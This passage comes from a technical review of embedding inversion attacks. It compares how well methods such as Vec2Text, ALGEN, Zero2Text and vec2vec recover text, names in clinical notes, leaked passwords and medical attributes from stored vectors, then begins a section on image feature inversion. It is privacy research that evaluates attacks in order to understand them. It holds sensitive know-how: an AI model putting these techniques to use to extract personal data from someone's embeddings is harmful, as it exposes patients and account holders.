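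The two sets of results agree on the trend but not on individual collections. The repeated scores are less than half the original ones for Natural Questions and BioASQ, and ten points higher for Climate-FEVER. Seputis and colleagues found signs in the logs that Morris and colleagues had used several versions of the decoders, some trained for longer, and had tested some collections on as few as 90 texts. A single row of the table could easily be off by ten or more BLEU points.

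Comparing collections with texts of similar length helps separate the effect of length from that of subject matter. MS MARCO and Climate-FEVER texts are almost equally long, but in the original results MS MARCO, the collection used for training, scores 15 points higher. The gap shrinks to three points in the repeat, so the original difference may not be a reliable measure of how much training on a collection helps. HotpotQA, another Wikipedia collection, has texts averaging 94.8 tokens, about the same as Natural Questions, yet Morris and colleagues scored 46.6 on HotpotQA and 32.7 on Natural Questions. The decoders had trained on neither collection, so something other than length or membership of the training set makes some texts easier to recover.

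Technical vocabulary doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to recovering text. Seven of the 19 collections have texts averaging more than 125 tokens. Among these, two biomedical collections, NFCorpus (25.8) and BioASQ (22.8), had the best original scores, and TREC-News had the worst. But BioASQ's score fell so far in the repeat that the order within this group may be due to chance.

The texts in these seven collections are also longer than the table suggests. The TREC-News articles average exactly 128.0 tokens, the maximum for these decoders, so practically every article was cut off at that point. The BEIR results for these articles therefore apply only to embeddings of their openings.

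### Names in clinical notes

The best evidence on unfamiliar text of a fixed length comes from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. The database has no real names, so Morris and colleagues used a version in which other researchers had filled the gaps with fake ones. They cut the clinical notes to 32 tokens, kept those that contained at least one name, and embedded them with GTR-base.

| | First guess | Vec2Text |
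|---|---|---|
| First names recovered | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| Last names recovered | 27.8% | 95.3% |
| Full names recovered | 10.8% | 89.2% |
| BLEU | 4.9 | 55.6 |
| Exact match | 0% | 26.0% |

Text length and encoder are the same in both tests, so they can't explain the fall in exact matches from 92% on Wikipedia to 26% on these notes. Vec2Text still recovered the right name in most of the notes it failed to reproduce exactly. Someone who steals a hospital's embeddings would care more about the names than the abbreviations, so the exact-match rate understates the danger.

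Names are also a good test of what the vector holds, because a fake name inserted into a note is unrelated to the patient's condition and a decoder could hardly guess it from the rest of the text.

Vec2Text's errors are mostly in the specialist parts of the notes. Morris and colleagues compared the originals with the reconstructions using a program that finds medical terms. Vec2Text did best on general words for events, such as "arrived" and "transferred", and worst on detailed descriptions, including words like "hypoxic" and entries that give a procedure with its time. In one example, it scrambled the abbreviations in a note about an intubated infant and changed the surname Arntson to Arpson, but preserved the meaning.

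A separate analysis of scientific papers supports this. Vec2Text was generally better at recovering words that were common in its training data, though it also recovered some words that were absent from that data, probably by assembling them from familiar tokens. Brackets and dashes were an exception, because Vec2Text often got them wrong even though they were common in the training data. These errors alone will prevent many exact matches without making the text harder to understand.

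### The same encoder with the wrong decoder

Seputis and colleagues confirmed the main result. Using the released GTR-base decoders with 50 rounds and beam search, they recovered 94.0% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly, compared with 92.0% in the original study. Without beam search, they recovered 59.1%, compared with the original 40.6%. For ada-002 passages averaging 81 tokens, they got 8.1%, compared with 8.0%. Because they used the trained models that Morris and colleagues had published, their results check the original measurements but not whether another team could build an equally good inverter from scratch.

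Seputis and colleagues could not reproduce one result. Morris and colleagues never released their ada-002 decoders for 32-token texts, so Seputis and colleagues had to use the ones for texts of up to 128 tokens and got an exact-match rate of 4.8%.

| Decoders for ada-002, tested on 32-token passages | BLEU | Exact match | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on texts of up to 32 tokens (Morris and colleagues) | 83.4 | 60.9% | 0.99 |
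| Trained on texts of up to 128 tokens (Seputis and colleagues) | 43.4 | 4.8% | 0.92 |

Both rows use the same encoder and passages from the same collection. The vectors must therefore have contained enough information to identify most of the passages, but the second pair of decoders failed to use it. A failed inversion is therefore weak evidence that an embedding lacks the information.

In this case, a cosine similarity of 0.92 shows that the reconstruction hasn't reached the target vector, so the search stopped while better candidates existed. More rounds of correction didn't help. Without beam search, BLEU fell from 40.8 after one round to 37.8 after twenty.

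Seputis and colleagues measured performance at different lengths and found that each released pair did best near its own training length. They have no clear explanation for the 128-token decoders' poor result at 32 tokens, but suspect that Morris and colleagues adjusted the longer model to complement the unreleased one. Shortness alone can't be the problem, because the same decoders scored 95.1 on Quora questions half as long. A likelier cause, which nobody seems to have tested, is the way the passages end. A Quora question is complete, while a web passage cut at 32 tokens usually breaks off in the middle of a sentence. The 128-token decoders trained on passages that averaged about 81 tokens, most of which must have ended before the limit, so they would rarely have seen a text that stops abruptly.

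### Passwords

Ordinary sentences are partly predictable, so a decoder can fill in some of their words without using the embedding. Passwords are much less predictable. Seputis and colleagues took 3,000 passwords from a 2015 leak at the web host 000Webhost, 1,000 at each of three strength levels, and tried to recover them from their embeddings.

| Strength | Examples | Average tokens | Exact match, ada-002 | Exact match, GTR-base |
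|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | josue12, mafia4 | 3.5 | 36% | 0% |
| Medium | tribon1399, huevos1998 | 4.6 | 22% | 0% |
| Hard | Nijiclanevolutionteam4, 5V7bWkzQxNAPVBzI | 11.2 | 4% | 0% |

The ada-002 decoders were trained on web passages, with no special training on passwords. Even a decoder that knew a password was a first name followed by two digits would have a hundred pairs of digits to choose from for each name, so it could not get 36% of the passwords right by guessing. The embeddings must therefore have retained the spelling of many of these strings, even though ada-002 is a tool for finding texts with related meanings and a string like "josue12" has almost no meaning.

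The results for hard passwords are harder to interpret. The category mixes random characters with ordinary words run together, and the published scores don't show which kind made up the 4% recovered. If they were all run-together words, we would learn nothing from the test about truly random strings. The same decoders recovered 66% of Quora questions in the original test, even though those are longer than the hard passwords. Familiar language makes recovery much easier. Either the encoder records unusual strings less precisely or the decoders are worse at spelling them out, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two.

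When the ada-002 decoders failed to recover an easy or medium password exactly, they seem to have gotten none of its tokens right. Partly correct guesses would have raised the average token F1 above the exact-match rate, but the two were equal, at 36 for easy passwords and 22 for medium ones. The GTR-base decoders had a token F1 of 37 on easy passwords, so they often found some of the right tokens, but they never produced a whole password.

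Seputis and colleagues suggest that the GTR-base decoders did worse because they had less training data, but text length may matter more. Those decoders trained on Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens. Nearly all the passages reached that limit, so the decoders had little chance to learn when to stop early. In another experiment by the same researchers, the GTR-base decoders scored a BLEU of only 35.9 on Quora questions, their worst result on five collections, while the ada-002 decoders do best on Quora. The zeros therefore don't show that GTR-base discards passwords.

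### Newer commercial encoders

The encoders in the original study are now old. Elaasar and Lopes trained Vec2Text for two newer commercial ones, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and for GTR-base as a reference. To stop differences in length from distorting the comparison between kinds of text, they restricted every test text to 60 to 80 characters. Each of the five categories had 800 texts:

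- The general instructions are requests that people might type to a chatbot.
- The health-related instructions come from the same source, selected by keywords such as "symptom" and "surgery".
- The paraphrased instructions are the general instructions as reworded by a language model, one paraphrase for each original.
- The Wikipedia passages are short extracts from articles.
- The code snippets are one or two lines of Python, JavaScript or SQL.

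| Exact match | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

Health-related instructions were the easiest texts to recover for all three encoders, whereas clinical notes were hard for Vec2Text in the earlier study, so medical subject matter evidently doesn't determine how easily a text is recovered. Elaasar and Lopes point out that many health questions follow a template, such as asking for the symptoms of some disease, and once a decoder has recovered the template, only the name of the disease is left. Clinical notes, by contrast, contain abbreviations and irregular punctuation. Elaasar and Lopes did not test the template explanation,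 but it fits both results.

Code was recovered worst in every test. In one example with text-embedding-3-small, a function that adds two numbers was recovered with different variable names and a broken last line. The decoders had trained on web passages, which contain little code, and a single wrong bracket prevents a match. The scoring is also slightly too lenient for code because it ignores capitalization, and changing a capital letter can break a program.

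The paraphrases are the most interesting category for the question of what an embedding keeps. If an embedding held only the meaning of an instruction, an original and a faithful paraphrase would have nearly the same vector, and the decoder would produce the same text for both. It could then match one of them at most. In fact it matched a fair share of each set, which suggests that the wording also leaves a trace in the vector. (The test is not airtight, since the scores don't show how often Vec2Text got both members of a pair right.)

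Even so, recovery was lower for paraphrases with all three encoders. With 800 texts per category, chance would seldom produce three drops this large, though each encoder had only one training run. The decoder may be replacing less common wording with more usual wording. In one published example, a question about strategies for managing a distributed engineering team came back as "What are the best practices for managing a remote team?", which keeps most of the meaning but is the more usual way to ask. Elaasar and Lopes warn that some of their displayed examples fall outside the length range of the test, so this one is only an illustration.

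GTR-base, the encoder that gave 92% in the original study, gives between 6% and 15% in Elaasar and Lopes's tests, so the difference between 92% and 47.4% does not show that newer encoders leak less. The lower rates come mainly from the lighter search, with at most five corrections, and the shorter training. The original study also tested on held-out passages of the same kind as its training data, while Elaasar and Lopes tested only on other sources. Their decoders had trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, and 60 to 80 characters of English prose is only about 15 to 20 tokens. Their matching rule is also looser, which makes their rates slightly higher than a strict rule would.

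The 66% of Quora questions that Morris and colleagues recovered from ada-002 are a closer comparison, since they were about as long and also came from outside the training data. However, that test used 50 rounds and beam search, so recovery from the newer encoders could plausibly match or exceed 66% under an equal attack. Elaasar and Lopes report how much a modest effort recovers and do not claim that their rates are an upper limit.

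### Unfamiliar to whom?

Whether a domain is unfamiliar depends on the decoder's training. If the decoder causes most of the loss on new material, a decoder with broad general knowledge should lose less. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this, using a method that trains no decoder for the task. A small general-purpose language model proposes possible next words, and the program uses the target encoder to check which ones bring the text closer to the target embedding.

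The test used 200 texts from MS MARCO and 200 from PubMed, a database of medical research. The results were scored with BLEU-2, which counts only single words and word pairs, so they can't be compared with the BLEU scores above.

| Encoder | BLEU-2, MS MARCO | BLEU-2, PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 17.1 | 18.0 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 16.4 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 13.5 | 10.9 |
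| GTR-base | 11.0 | 8.4 |

Medical text was no harder to recover than web text for the two OpenAI encoders, but the score fell by about a fifth for the other two. This weakly supports the view that the decoder causes much of the drop in recovery on unfamiliar material. Kim and colleagues recovered little of the text in either domain, so their method may not be sensitive enough to show where wording is harder to recover.

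Kim and colleagues also report very low scores for Vec2Text on the same texts, with BLEU-2 below 3 throughout. They trained it on only 1,000 examples, the amount they assumed an attacker would have, whereas the original study used millions. Their scores therefore don't show how much Vec2Text can recover with enough training data.

### Where the length limit stands

Exact recovery from a single pooled text embedding is still reliable only up to around 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen English words. At about 81 tokens, exact recovery succeeds for one passage in twelve. At 128 tokens, Vec2Text recovers many of the words but seldom their order, and Morris and colleagues did not test longer texts. Many encoders accept thousands of tokens, and the passages companies store are often longer than 128 tokens.

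Later work has mostly changed the method, not the length of the texts tested. Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, fills in all the words in parallel over eight passes, without querying the encoder, but tests this on 32-token sequences. Seputis and colleagues widened Vec2Text's beam to 32 and extended it to 128 rounds, and both changes improved recovery, again on 32-token passages. A wider beam and more rounds might also help with longer texts, where the original search was no more thorough than for short ones.

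Researchers have recovered longer texts from other kinds of representation. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) inverts the internal states of large language models, which include a vector for every token. It trained its decoder on prompts of up to 3,384 tokens, truncated to various limits. For models with 70 billion parameters, a limit of 512 tokens worked best and the decoder recovered some prompts exactly, while a limit of 1,024 could make the results worse. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) attempts to recover whole document pages, which some search systems store as images with many vectors per page. In both cases the amount of stored data grows with the input, so neither result shows that longer texts can be recovered from a pooled embedding.

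The vector has room for longer texts, so its capacity doesn't explain that limit. Specifying 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes at most 1,916 bits, while the 1,536 numbers in an ada-002 embedding hold 24,576 bits if each is stored in 16 bits. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) shows that a language model can use much of this kind of capacity. Its method has no encoder and instead adjusts a separate vector for each text until a frozen language model can reproduce the text from it. The longest text reproduced this way had 1,568 tokens.

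These vectors are very different from ordinary embeddings because the method optimises each one only to reproduce its text. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) finds that they do not preserve the language model's abilities on other tasks, which a vector that captured the text's meaning should do. It also finds that the frozen model doing the reconstruction limits how much text a vector can hold. Training an encoder for search provides no comparable reward for storing every word of a long passage. The encoder may still store more words than Vec2Text can recover, but testing this would require a stronger decoder for long texts than anyone has yet reported.

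## Does recovery need a decoder trained for that particular encoder?

Vec2Text relies heavily on access to the encoder it attacks, both in training and during the search. Later methods use less. If a detail can still be recovered without this access, it must be easy to extract from the vector, and different encoders probably store it in similar ways. If it can't be recovered, the cause could be the vector or a weaker method.

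| Method | Text–vector pairs from the target encoder | Queries to the target encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text (2023) | Millions | Yes |
| Surrogate attack (2024) | 8,000 | No |
| ALGEN (2025) | 1 to 1,000 | No |
| ZSInvert (2025) | None in advance | Yes |
| Zero2Text (2026) | None in advance | Yes |
| vec2vec (2025) | None, but many vectors without their texts | No |

Several of these papers use ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. For example, "the doctor called the nurse" and "the nurse called the doctor" share "the … called the", which is three words out of five, so the score is 60 out of 100.

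### A few pairs and a linear map

ALGEN separates reading a vector from dealing with an unfamiliar encoder. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, first trained a decoder for an encoder of their own, using 150,000 public texts. This step needs nothing from the target encoder. They then assumed that an attacker had obtained a small number of texts together with their vectors from the target encoder. The attacker embeds the same texts with the attack encoder and looks for a matrix $W$ that turns one set of vectors into the other:

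$$\min_W \sum_{i=1}^{b} \lVert a_i - v_i W \rVert^2,$$

where $v_i$ is the target encoder's vector for text $i$, $a_i$ is the attack encoder's vector for the same text, and $b$ is the number of pairs. This is ordinary least squares, which a computer solves in one step. To invert a new vector, the attacker multiplies it by $W$ and passes the result to the decoder.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 200 texts from the same web collection as the training texts and the pairs. For comparison, they trained Vec2Text on the same 1,000 pairs for four of the encoders.

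| Source of the vectors | ROUGE-L, Vec2Text | ROUGE-L, ALGEN | BLEU-2, ALGEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 15.8 | 45.8 | 33.9 |
| GTR | 10.3 | 38.3 | 26.2 |
| mT5 | 16.0 | 43.4 | 31.0 |
| mBERT | 16.0 | 39.9 | 28.7 |
| ada-002 | – | 41.5 | 28.7 |
| text-embedding-3-large | – | 41.3 | 28.7 |
| ALGEN's own encoder, no map needed | – | 54.2 | 40.7 |
| Random vectors | – | 7.1 | 0.6 |

The decoder scores only 54 on vectors from the encoder it was trained for, so no map is likely to do much better. Switching to a different encoder lowers the score by another 8 to 16 points. A linear map can only rotate, stretch and flatten a space, yet it preserves most of what this decoder can recover, so much of the information must be arranged similarly in all six encoders. The reconstructions contain many of the right words and some of the right phrases, and a few sentences come back almost exactly.

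The abstract also claims that one leaked pair is enough for a partly successful attack, because the ROUGE-L score is then about 10, compared with 7 for random vectors. The algebra makes this doubtful. With a single pair $(v, a)$, the smallest matrix that fits gives

$$eW = \frac{e\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,a$$

for any new vector $e$. The result always lies along the line through $a$, whatever text $e$ came from, and only its length and sign can vary. The decoder is in effect reading the text the attacker already has. The three extra points probably reflect the fact that a vector from a real text leads to more normal English than a random vector does. With 30 pairs the mapped vectors can vary in 30 directions, and the score of over 20 is better evidence that something about the target text has come through.

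ALGEN also depends on pairs that resemble the texts under attack. Kim and colleagues, whose own method competes with it, fitted ALGEN on 1,000 pairs from the same web collection but tested it on MS MARCO and PubMed. ROUGE-L was 14 to 16 and BLEU-2 was below 3, so ALGEN still found some of the right words but almost none of the right word pairs. This result is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' claim that ALGEN transfers well between domains. The map may not be the cause, though, because a decoder trained on one kind of text may also write the other kind badly.

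An earlier attack needed more pairs and recovered less. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (Huang, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) added a linear layer to an existing encoder and trained that layer on 8,000 leaked pairs to imitate the target encoder. The training penalised differences between the real and imitated vectors, and differences in how similar the documents were to one another under each set of vectors. The attacker can query this surrogate freely to generate as many pairs as needed to train a decoder, then use the decoder to recover text from the real vectors.

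On questions and answers, film reviews and news, the surrogate attack scored a ROUGE-L of 10 to 22, while a decoder trained directly on the 8,000 pairs scored 5 to 15. The surrogate helps, but scores this low mean it recovered little of the wording. On clinical notes, however, Huang and colleagues could identify a patient's age, sex and disease with 80 to 99% accuracy. These figures may overstate how much came from the vectors, because accuracy is easier to achieve when one answer is much more common than the others. Even so, the attack can reveal a diagnosis when it recovers very little of a document's wording.

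### Queries instead of training

ZSInvert and Zero2Text train no decoder for the target encoder. They use a general-purpose language model to propose text and the encoder to score it. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) describes how ZSInvert does this. A language model first writes a rough candidate from an open-ended prompt. It then repeatedly paraphrases and corrects the candidate, while a beam search keeps the versions whose embeddings are closest to the target. Unlike Vec2Text's corrector, the language model has not been trained to infer edits from the difference between two embeddings, so the encoder's feedback serves only to rank versions by how close they are to the target.

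ZSInvert mainly recovers what a text is about. When Jha and colleagues used it on translated email vectors (described below), it reconstructed an email announcing that an expense report was ready for approval as a text about an "upcoming expense statement", which keeps the subject but hardly any of the phrasing.

Zero2Text builds its text one token at a time and tries to save on queries. At each step, the language model Qwen3-0.6B suggests possible next tokens, and the program embeds the resulting sentences with a local encoder. It sends only some of these sentences to the target encoder. From the answers it fits a linear map between the two encoders, much like ALGEN's but with a penalty on large weights, and uses the map to estimate the vectors of the sentences it didn't send. It then scores every candidate $i$ by

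$$S_i = Z(y_i) + \mathrm{conf}_t\, Z\big(\cos(\tilde{e}_i, e)\big).$$

Here $y_i$ is the language model's score for the token, $\tilde{e}_i$ is the candidate's vector in the target encoder's space, $e$ is the target embedding, and $Z$ puts both terms on a common scale. The weight $\mathrm{conf}_t$ is the average cosine similarity between the mapped vectors and the true ones, so the program relies more on the embedding as the map improves. The number of queries shrinks with each token.

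Zero2Text therefore does use text–vector pairs, but it makes them during the attack, from sentences that already resemble the target. This may explain why it does better than ALGEN when the domain is unknown. On MS MARCO and PubMed, it scored a ROUGE-L of 17 to 26, compared with 14 to 16 for ALGEN and 5 to 7 for the surrogate attack. It got about a third of the single words right for the two OpenAI encoders and about a quarter for the other two, and its BLEU-2 scores, reported earlier, were between 8 and 18. Kim and colleagues call this high-precision inversion, which is too generous given these scores.

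The final texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.64 to 0.75 to their targets. The original text would score 1, so the search stopped far from the best answer. A program that chooses tokens from left to right has to compare unfinished sentences with the vector of a finished one, and it can't easily undo an early mistake. The language model is also very small by current standards. Zero2Text's low scores reflect the limits of this kind of search more than what the vectors contain.

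Both methods assume that the attacker can query the encoder. This condition is often easy to meet, because many organisations use encoders that anyone can download or rent. An attacker who knows which encoder produced the vectors can run it without access to the victim's system, and could even train Vec2Text for it. Raelijohn and colleagues show that an attacker can sometimes identify the encoder without seeing any vectors. The attacker sends a question to a search system that uses public documents and compares the documents it returns with those that each candidate encoder would have returned. The attacker eliminates any candidate that gives a different set, and a well-chosen question can rule out several at once. The method works only if the right encoder is among the candidates.

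### Translation without pairs or encoder access

vec2vec, which Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, introduced and revised in January 2026, removes both the pairs and the queries. The attacker has a large collection of vectors from an unknown encoder and knows little more than that they represent English text. The attacker can also embed other texts with a known encoder. The aim is to translate each unknown vector into the one that the known encoder would have produced for the same text.

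The translator first maps vectors from both encoders into a shared space, using a small network called an adapter for each. A common network processes them there, and a second pair of adapters maps them out into either encoder's space. With no matching pairs to learn from, training relies on four indirect demands:

- Other networks, called discriminators, try to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool them.
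- A vector translated into the other space and back should return to where it started.
- A vector that enters the shared space and goes back to its own encoder's space should also be unchanged.
- Two vectors should be about as similar after translation as before.

A translator could fool the discriminators with a perfectly realistic set of vectors and still assign each one to the wrong text. The other requirements make that harder because they preserve the relations between texts. In a test translating from the encoder GTE to GTR, 91% of translated vectors were nearest to their correct counterpart among 8,192 candidates. This fell to 0% when Jha and colleagues removed any one of the similarity requirement, the return trip or the discriminators in the shared space.

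Each vec2vec translator learned from two separate sets of one million passages from Natural Questions, with no text in both. The baseline for comparison was optimal transport, a family of methods that match the points in one set to those in another. The baseline had an advantage because it received the correct target vectors in shuffled order, while vec2vec had to generate its output without seeing them.

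| Translation | Cosine, vec2vec | Correct match, vec2vec | Cosine, baseline | Correct match, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.80 | 99% | 0.70 | 0% |
| GTR to GTE | 0.87 | 93% | 0.85 | 0% |
| GTR to E5 | 0.83 | 84% | 0.83 | 0% |
| E5 to GTR | 0.74 | 82% | 0.70 | 0% |
| Stella to GTE | 0.92 | 100% | 0.87 | 100% |
| CLIP to Granite | 0.74 | 72% | 0.69 | 0% |
| GTE to CLIP | 0.62 | 0% | 0.76 | 0% |

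Across all pairs of text-only encoders in the main test, the average cosine similarity ranges from 0.74 to 0.92. (The introduction mentions values up to 0.96.) These values mean little by themselves, and the share of correct matches is much better evidence. From GTR to E5, the baseline has the same cosine as vec2vec, but vec2vec gets 84% of matches right and the baseline gets 0%. The baseline's output is a weighted average of many candidate vectors, which in some encoders' spaces is fairly close to every vector.

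The perfect score from Stella to GTE is also weak evidence, because Stella, GTE and E5 were all developed from BERT and their vectors are so alike that 99 to 100% match correctly without translation. Encoders with different origins are a better test, since their untranslated vectors match no better than chance. On those pairs, vec2vec gets 82 to 100% right. It also gets about 90% right among 1,024 candidates between GTE and Qwen, which has 37 times as many parameters.

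Training is unreliable, however. For one pair of unrelated encoders, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% correct matches within the allotted training time, compared with 14 of 15 for related encoders. Jha and colleagues report the best of several runs, but a real attacker would have no correct matches to check against and would have to identify a good run some other way. The attack also needs many vectors. The GTE-to-GTR translator's accuracy was 81% with 50,000 GTE vectors but only 1% with 10,000.

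### What the translated vectors reveal

To extract attributes, Jha and colleagues embedded a list of labels with the known encoder and found the labels nearest to each translated vector. For tweets, they picked the nearest of 19 topics. When vectors were translated between unrelated encoders, this topic was correct 24 to 37% of the time, about as often as with genuine vectors from a single encoder (24 to 34%). Translation therefore barely reduced accuracy on this test, although matching to the nearest label is a weak way to identify topics.

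Medical records were much harder. The list contained 2,673 disease descriptions, and a record counted as a success if at least one of the ten nearest descriptions was right. Between unrelated encoders, the success rate was 9 to 36% with vec2vec, 76 to 100% with genuine vectors, and 3 to 20% with untranslated vectors. For two of the fourteen translations, vec2vec did no better than the untranslated vectors. Between related encoders, it did worse than the untranslated vectors in all six cases.

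The translators were trained on Wikipedia answers, and the share of correct matches also fell on these records, to between 1% and 60% for unrelated encoders. The cosine similarities hardly changed. From GTR to E5, the cosine was still 0.82, but only 1% of the matches were correct. Jha and colleagues treat the disease results as evidence that the shared space is universal, partly because it handles disease names absent from the training data. The results show that some medical meaning survives, but translation lost most of what an ordinary search could have found.

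They also ran ZSInvert on the translated vectors of 50 Enron emails, and GPT-4o judged whether each reconstruction leaked any information about its original. For the best pair of encoders, it found leaks in 80% of the emails. The highest rate for tweets was 67%. This is a lenient test, because a reconstruction can pass by getting one name or the general subject right. Still, some reconstructions revealed names, dates or financial matters. For example, an email to John listing trades was reconstructed as a fragment about future transactions and "John G".

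### How much geometry do encoders share?

vec2vec builds on an idea that Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They suggested that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a common one, even if some networks learn from text and others from images. Jha and colleagues propose what they call the strong version. It covers networks with the same objective and the same type of input, and claims that they converge so closely that a program can learn to translate between them without any matching examples.

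The strong version is narrower in one respect, as it doesn't require text and image networks to agree. The main challenge from 2026 concerns that agreement. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the measure that Huh and colleagues used. The measure takes a captioned picture, finds the ten nearest pictures according to an image encoder and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, and counts how many belong to the same items. The overlap fell from 13.5% with 1,024 items to choose from to 0.8% with 15 million.

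They explain the fall by the density of the collection. In a small one, the nearest item to a car may be the only other car, so it is the closest match in both networks. In a large one, the closest matches can be cars in the same pose for the image encoder but captions about the same make for the language model. The two networks have similar broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Agreement between networks of the same type stayed stable as the collection grew, so the finding does not undermine vec2vec's results for text encoders. It makes the weak results with CLIP less surprising, though the main CLIP tests used only text. In a smaller test with pictures, Jha and colleagues translated Granite's caption vectors into CLIP's space and searched 5,000 images. The right image was among the top 16 for 23% of captions, compared with 75% for CLIP's own caption vectors.

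Koepke and colleagues also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who corrected several similarity measures for the effects of network size. After the correction, most of the evidence that overall layouts converge disappeared, but agreement about near neighbours remained. However, *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) applies the strong hypothesis to vectors learned from brain scans of people looking at photographs. Rotations learned without paired samples could translate one person's vectors into another's. This is some support for the general idea, but it concerns pictures and brains, and the study tested retrieval, not directly whether distances are preserved.

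For text encoders, vec2vec's own matches remain the best evidence of a shared geometry, but they show little about whether encoders store wording in the same way. Picking the right text out of 8,192 takes only 13 bits. Writing out a 64-token passage, the length used in training, takes up to 958 bits with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. English is predictable enough to need far fewer, but still many more than 13. Two encoders could therefore match well enough to tell thousands of passages apart and yet store the exact phrasing in unrelated ways.

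### Is specialised training necessary for exact wording?

So far, only Vec2Text has shown reliable exact recovery from ordinary pooled embeddings, using millions of pairs and repeated queries. The papers on ALGEN, the surrogate attack, Zero2Text and vec2vec don't report exact matches, and their other scores suggest there would be few. Topics and some personal attributes can be recovered with much less encoder-specific information. The loss can still be large, as the disease results show, so recovering attributes can also depend on such information.

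This pattern fits the Nabo Gass example, where a text with two wrong details had a cosine of 0.99 to the target. vec2vec's translations into GTR's space have an average cosine of only 0.74 to 0.82 to their targets, lower than the 0.91 for Vec2Text's first guesses for GTR, none of which were exactly right. Errors of that size can easily exceed the differences that distinguish one date or name from another. A decoder might still learn to correct them if the translator makes them consistently.

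The comparison doesn't prove that specialised training is necessary, though, because the methods with less help also had weaker decoders or searches. ALGEN's decoder reached only 54 even on vectors from its own encoder, which needed no translation. A fairer test would use one strong decoder throughout and change only how the vectors reach it. Existing tools would allow this, since Morris and colleagues published Vec2Text decoders for GTR, and both ALGEN's linear map and vec2vec can turn other encoders' vectors into GTR vectors. Jha and colleagues chose ZSInvert instead because Vec2Text needs a trained decoder for each embedding space, but the one for GTR was already available.

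## How much of an image can be rebuilt from its features?

Image inversion can recover a nearly perfect picture from the early layers of a network. Older methods recovered little more than colours and rough outlines from the last layers. A modern image generator given CLIP's patch vectors produces pictures that match the original in layout and pose, though not pixel by pixel. Results from a single vector vary with the encoder. The effect of having fewer vectors is clearest in document search, where one attack recovered 47% of the words on a page from about a thousand vectors and 8% after pooling reduced their number.

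Exact recovery, the usual goal for text, makes little sense for photographs because two pictures can differ slightly in every pixel and look identical. Researchers instead ask which properties survive, such as colour, position and texture. An image network computes a new set of vectors, called features, at each layer, and researchers invert these as well as the final embedding. Inverting each layer in turn shows how far into the network a property remains recoverable.

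### Changing the pixels until the features match

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, studied convolutional networks (CNNs), which apply small filters across the whole picture. Their method needs no training. For a picture with known features $\Phi_0$, it looks for

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \lVert \Phi(x)-\Phi_0\rVert^2 + \lambda R(x),$$

where $\Phi$ is the network up to the chosen layer, $R$ penalises pictures that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. The program starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would move the features, and adjusts all the pixels to reduce the mismatch. It then repeats this many times. Song and Raghunathan had to blend words together to search in this way, but pixel values can change gradually.

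According to *Visual Language Modeling on CNN Image Representations* (2015), Mahendran and Vedaldi used the penalty to suppress isolated spikes and keep colours within a natural range, and without such a prior the results could not be interpreted. Many pixel patterns therefore fit the same features, including some that show nothing recognisable. Two texts can also share an embedding, but this kind of overlap is far more common with images, because nearly all possible arrangements of pixels are noise.

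Mahendran and Vedaldi argue that their reconstructions contain only information from the features, because the prior is so generic. This is nearly right, although the prior adds some smoothness. They found that several layers keep "photographically accurate information" about the image. The layers differ in how much they respond to geometric changes, such as a shift in position, and to photometric ones, such as a change in brightness. If a layer's features hardly change when an object moves a little, no method can recover the object's exact position from them.

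### A network trained to invert

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Inverting Visual Representations With Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network $g$ to turn features back into pictures. Training minimises the error in the picture,

$$\lVert x - g(\Phi(x))\rVert^2,$$

whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi minimised the error in the features. Once trained, the network inverts a set of features in a single pass of about 5 milliseconds. It needs only pairs of pictures and features, so it also works on older hand-designed image descriptors for which nobody can calculate gradients. Dosovitskiy and Brox point out that the same would hold for recordings from a real brain. Their decoder has no hand-written prior and learns from its training pictures what pictures look like.

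Squared error has a side effect, which *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* explains in connection with printed text. The output with the lowest expected error is the average of all the pictures that fit the features,

$$g(\Phi_0) = \mathbb{E}\big[x \mid \Phi(x)=\Phi_0\big].$$

If the features establish that there is an edge but leave its position uncertain by a few pixels, the average of the possible images shows a soft edge. If they don't determine the texture of a lawn, the average is plain green. Blur makes such reconstructions unattractive but easy to interpret, because it marks detail that the decoder could not determine.

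Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered the colours and rough contours of a picture from the higher layers of a network trained on ImageNet. More surprisingly, they could also do so from the predicted class probabilities, the network's final output, which has one number for each category and serves only to name the object. Colour may survive there because the small probabilities of the wrong categories also depend on the picture. A bird photographed against a blue sky could get slightly higher probabilities for airliners and parachutes than the same bird on a branch. Classification does not require the network to keep such information, but some of it evidently remains.

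### Searching through an image generator

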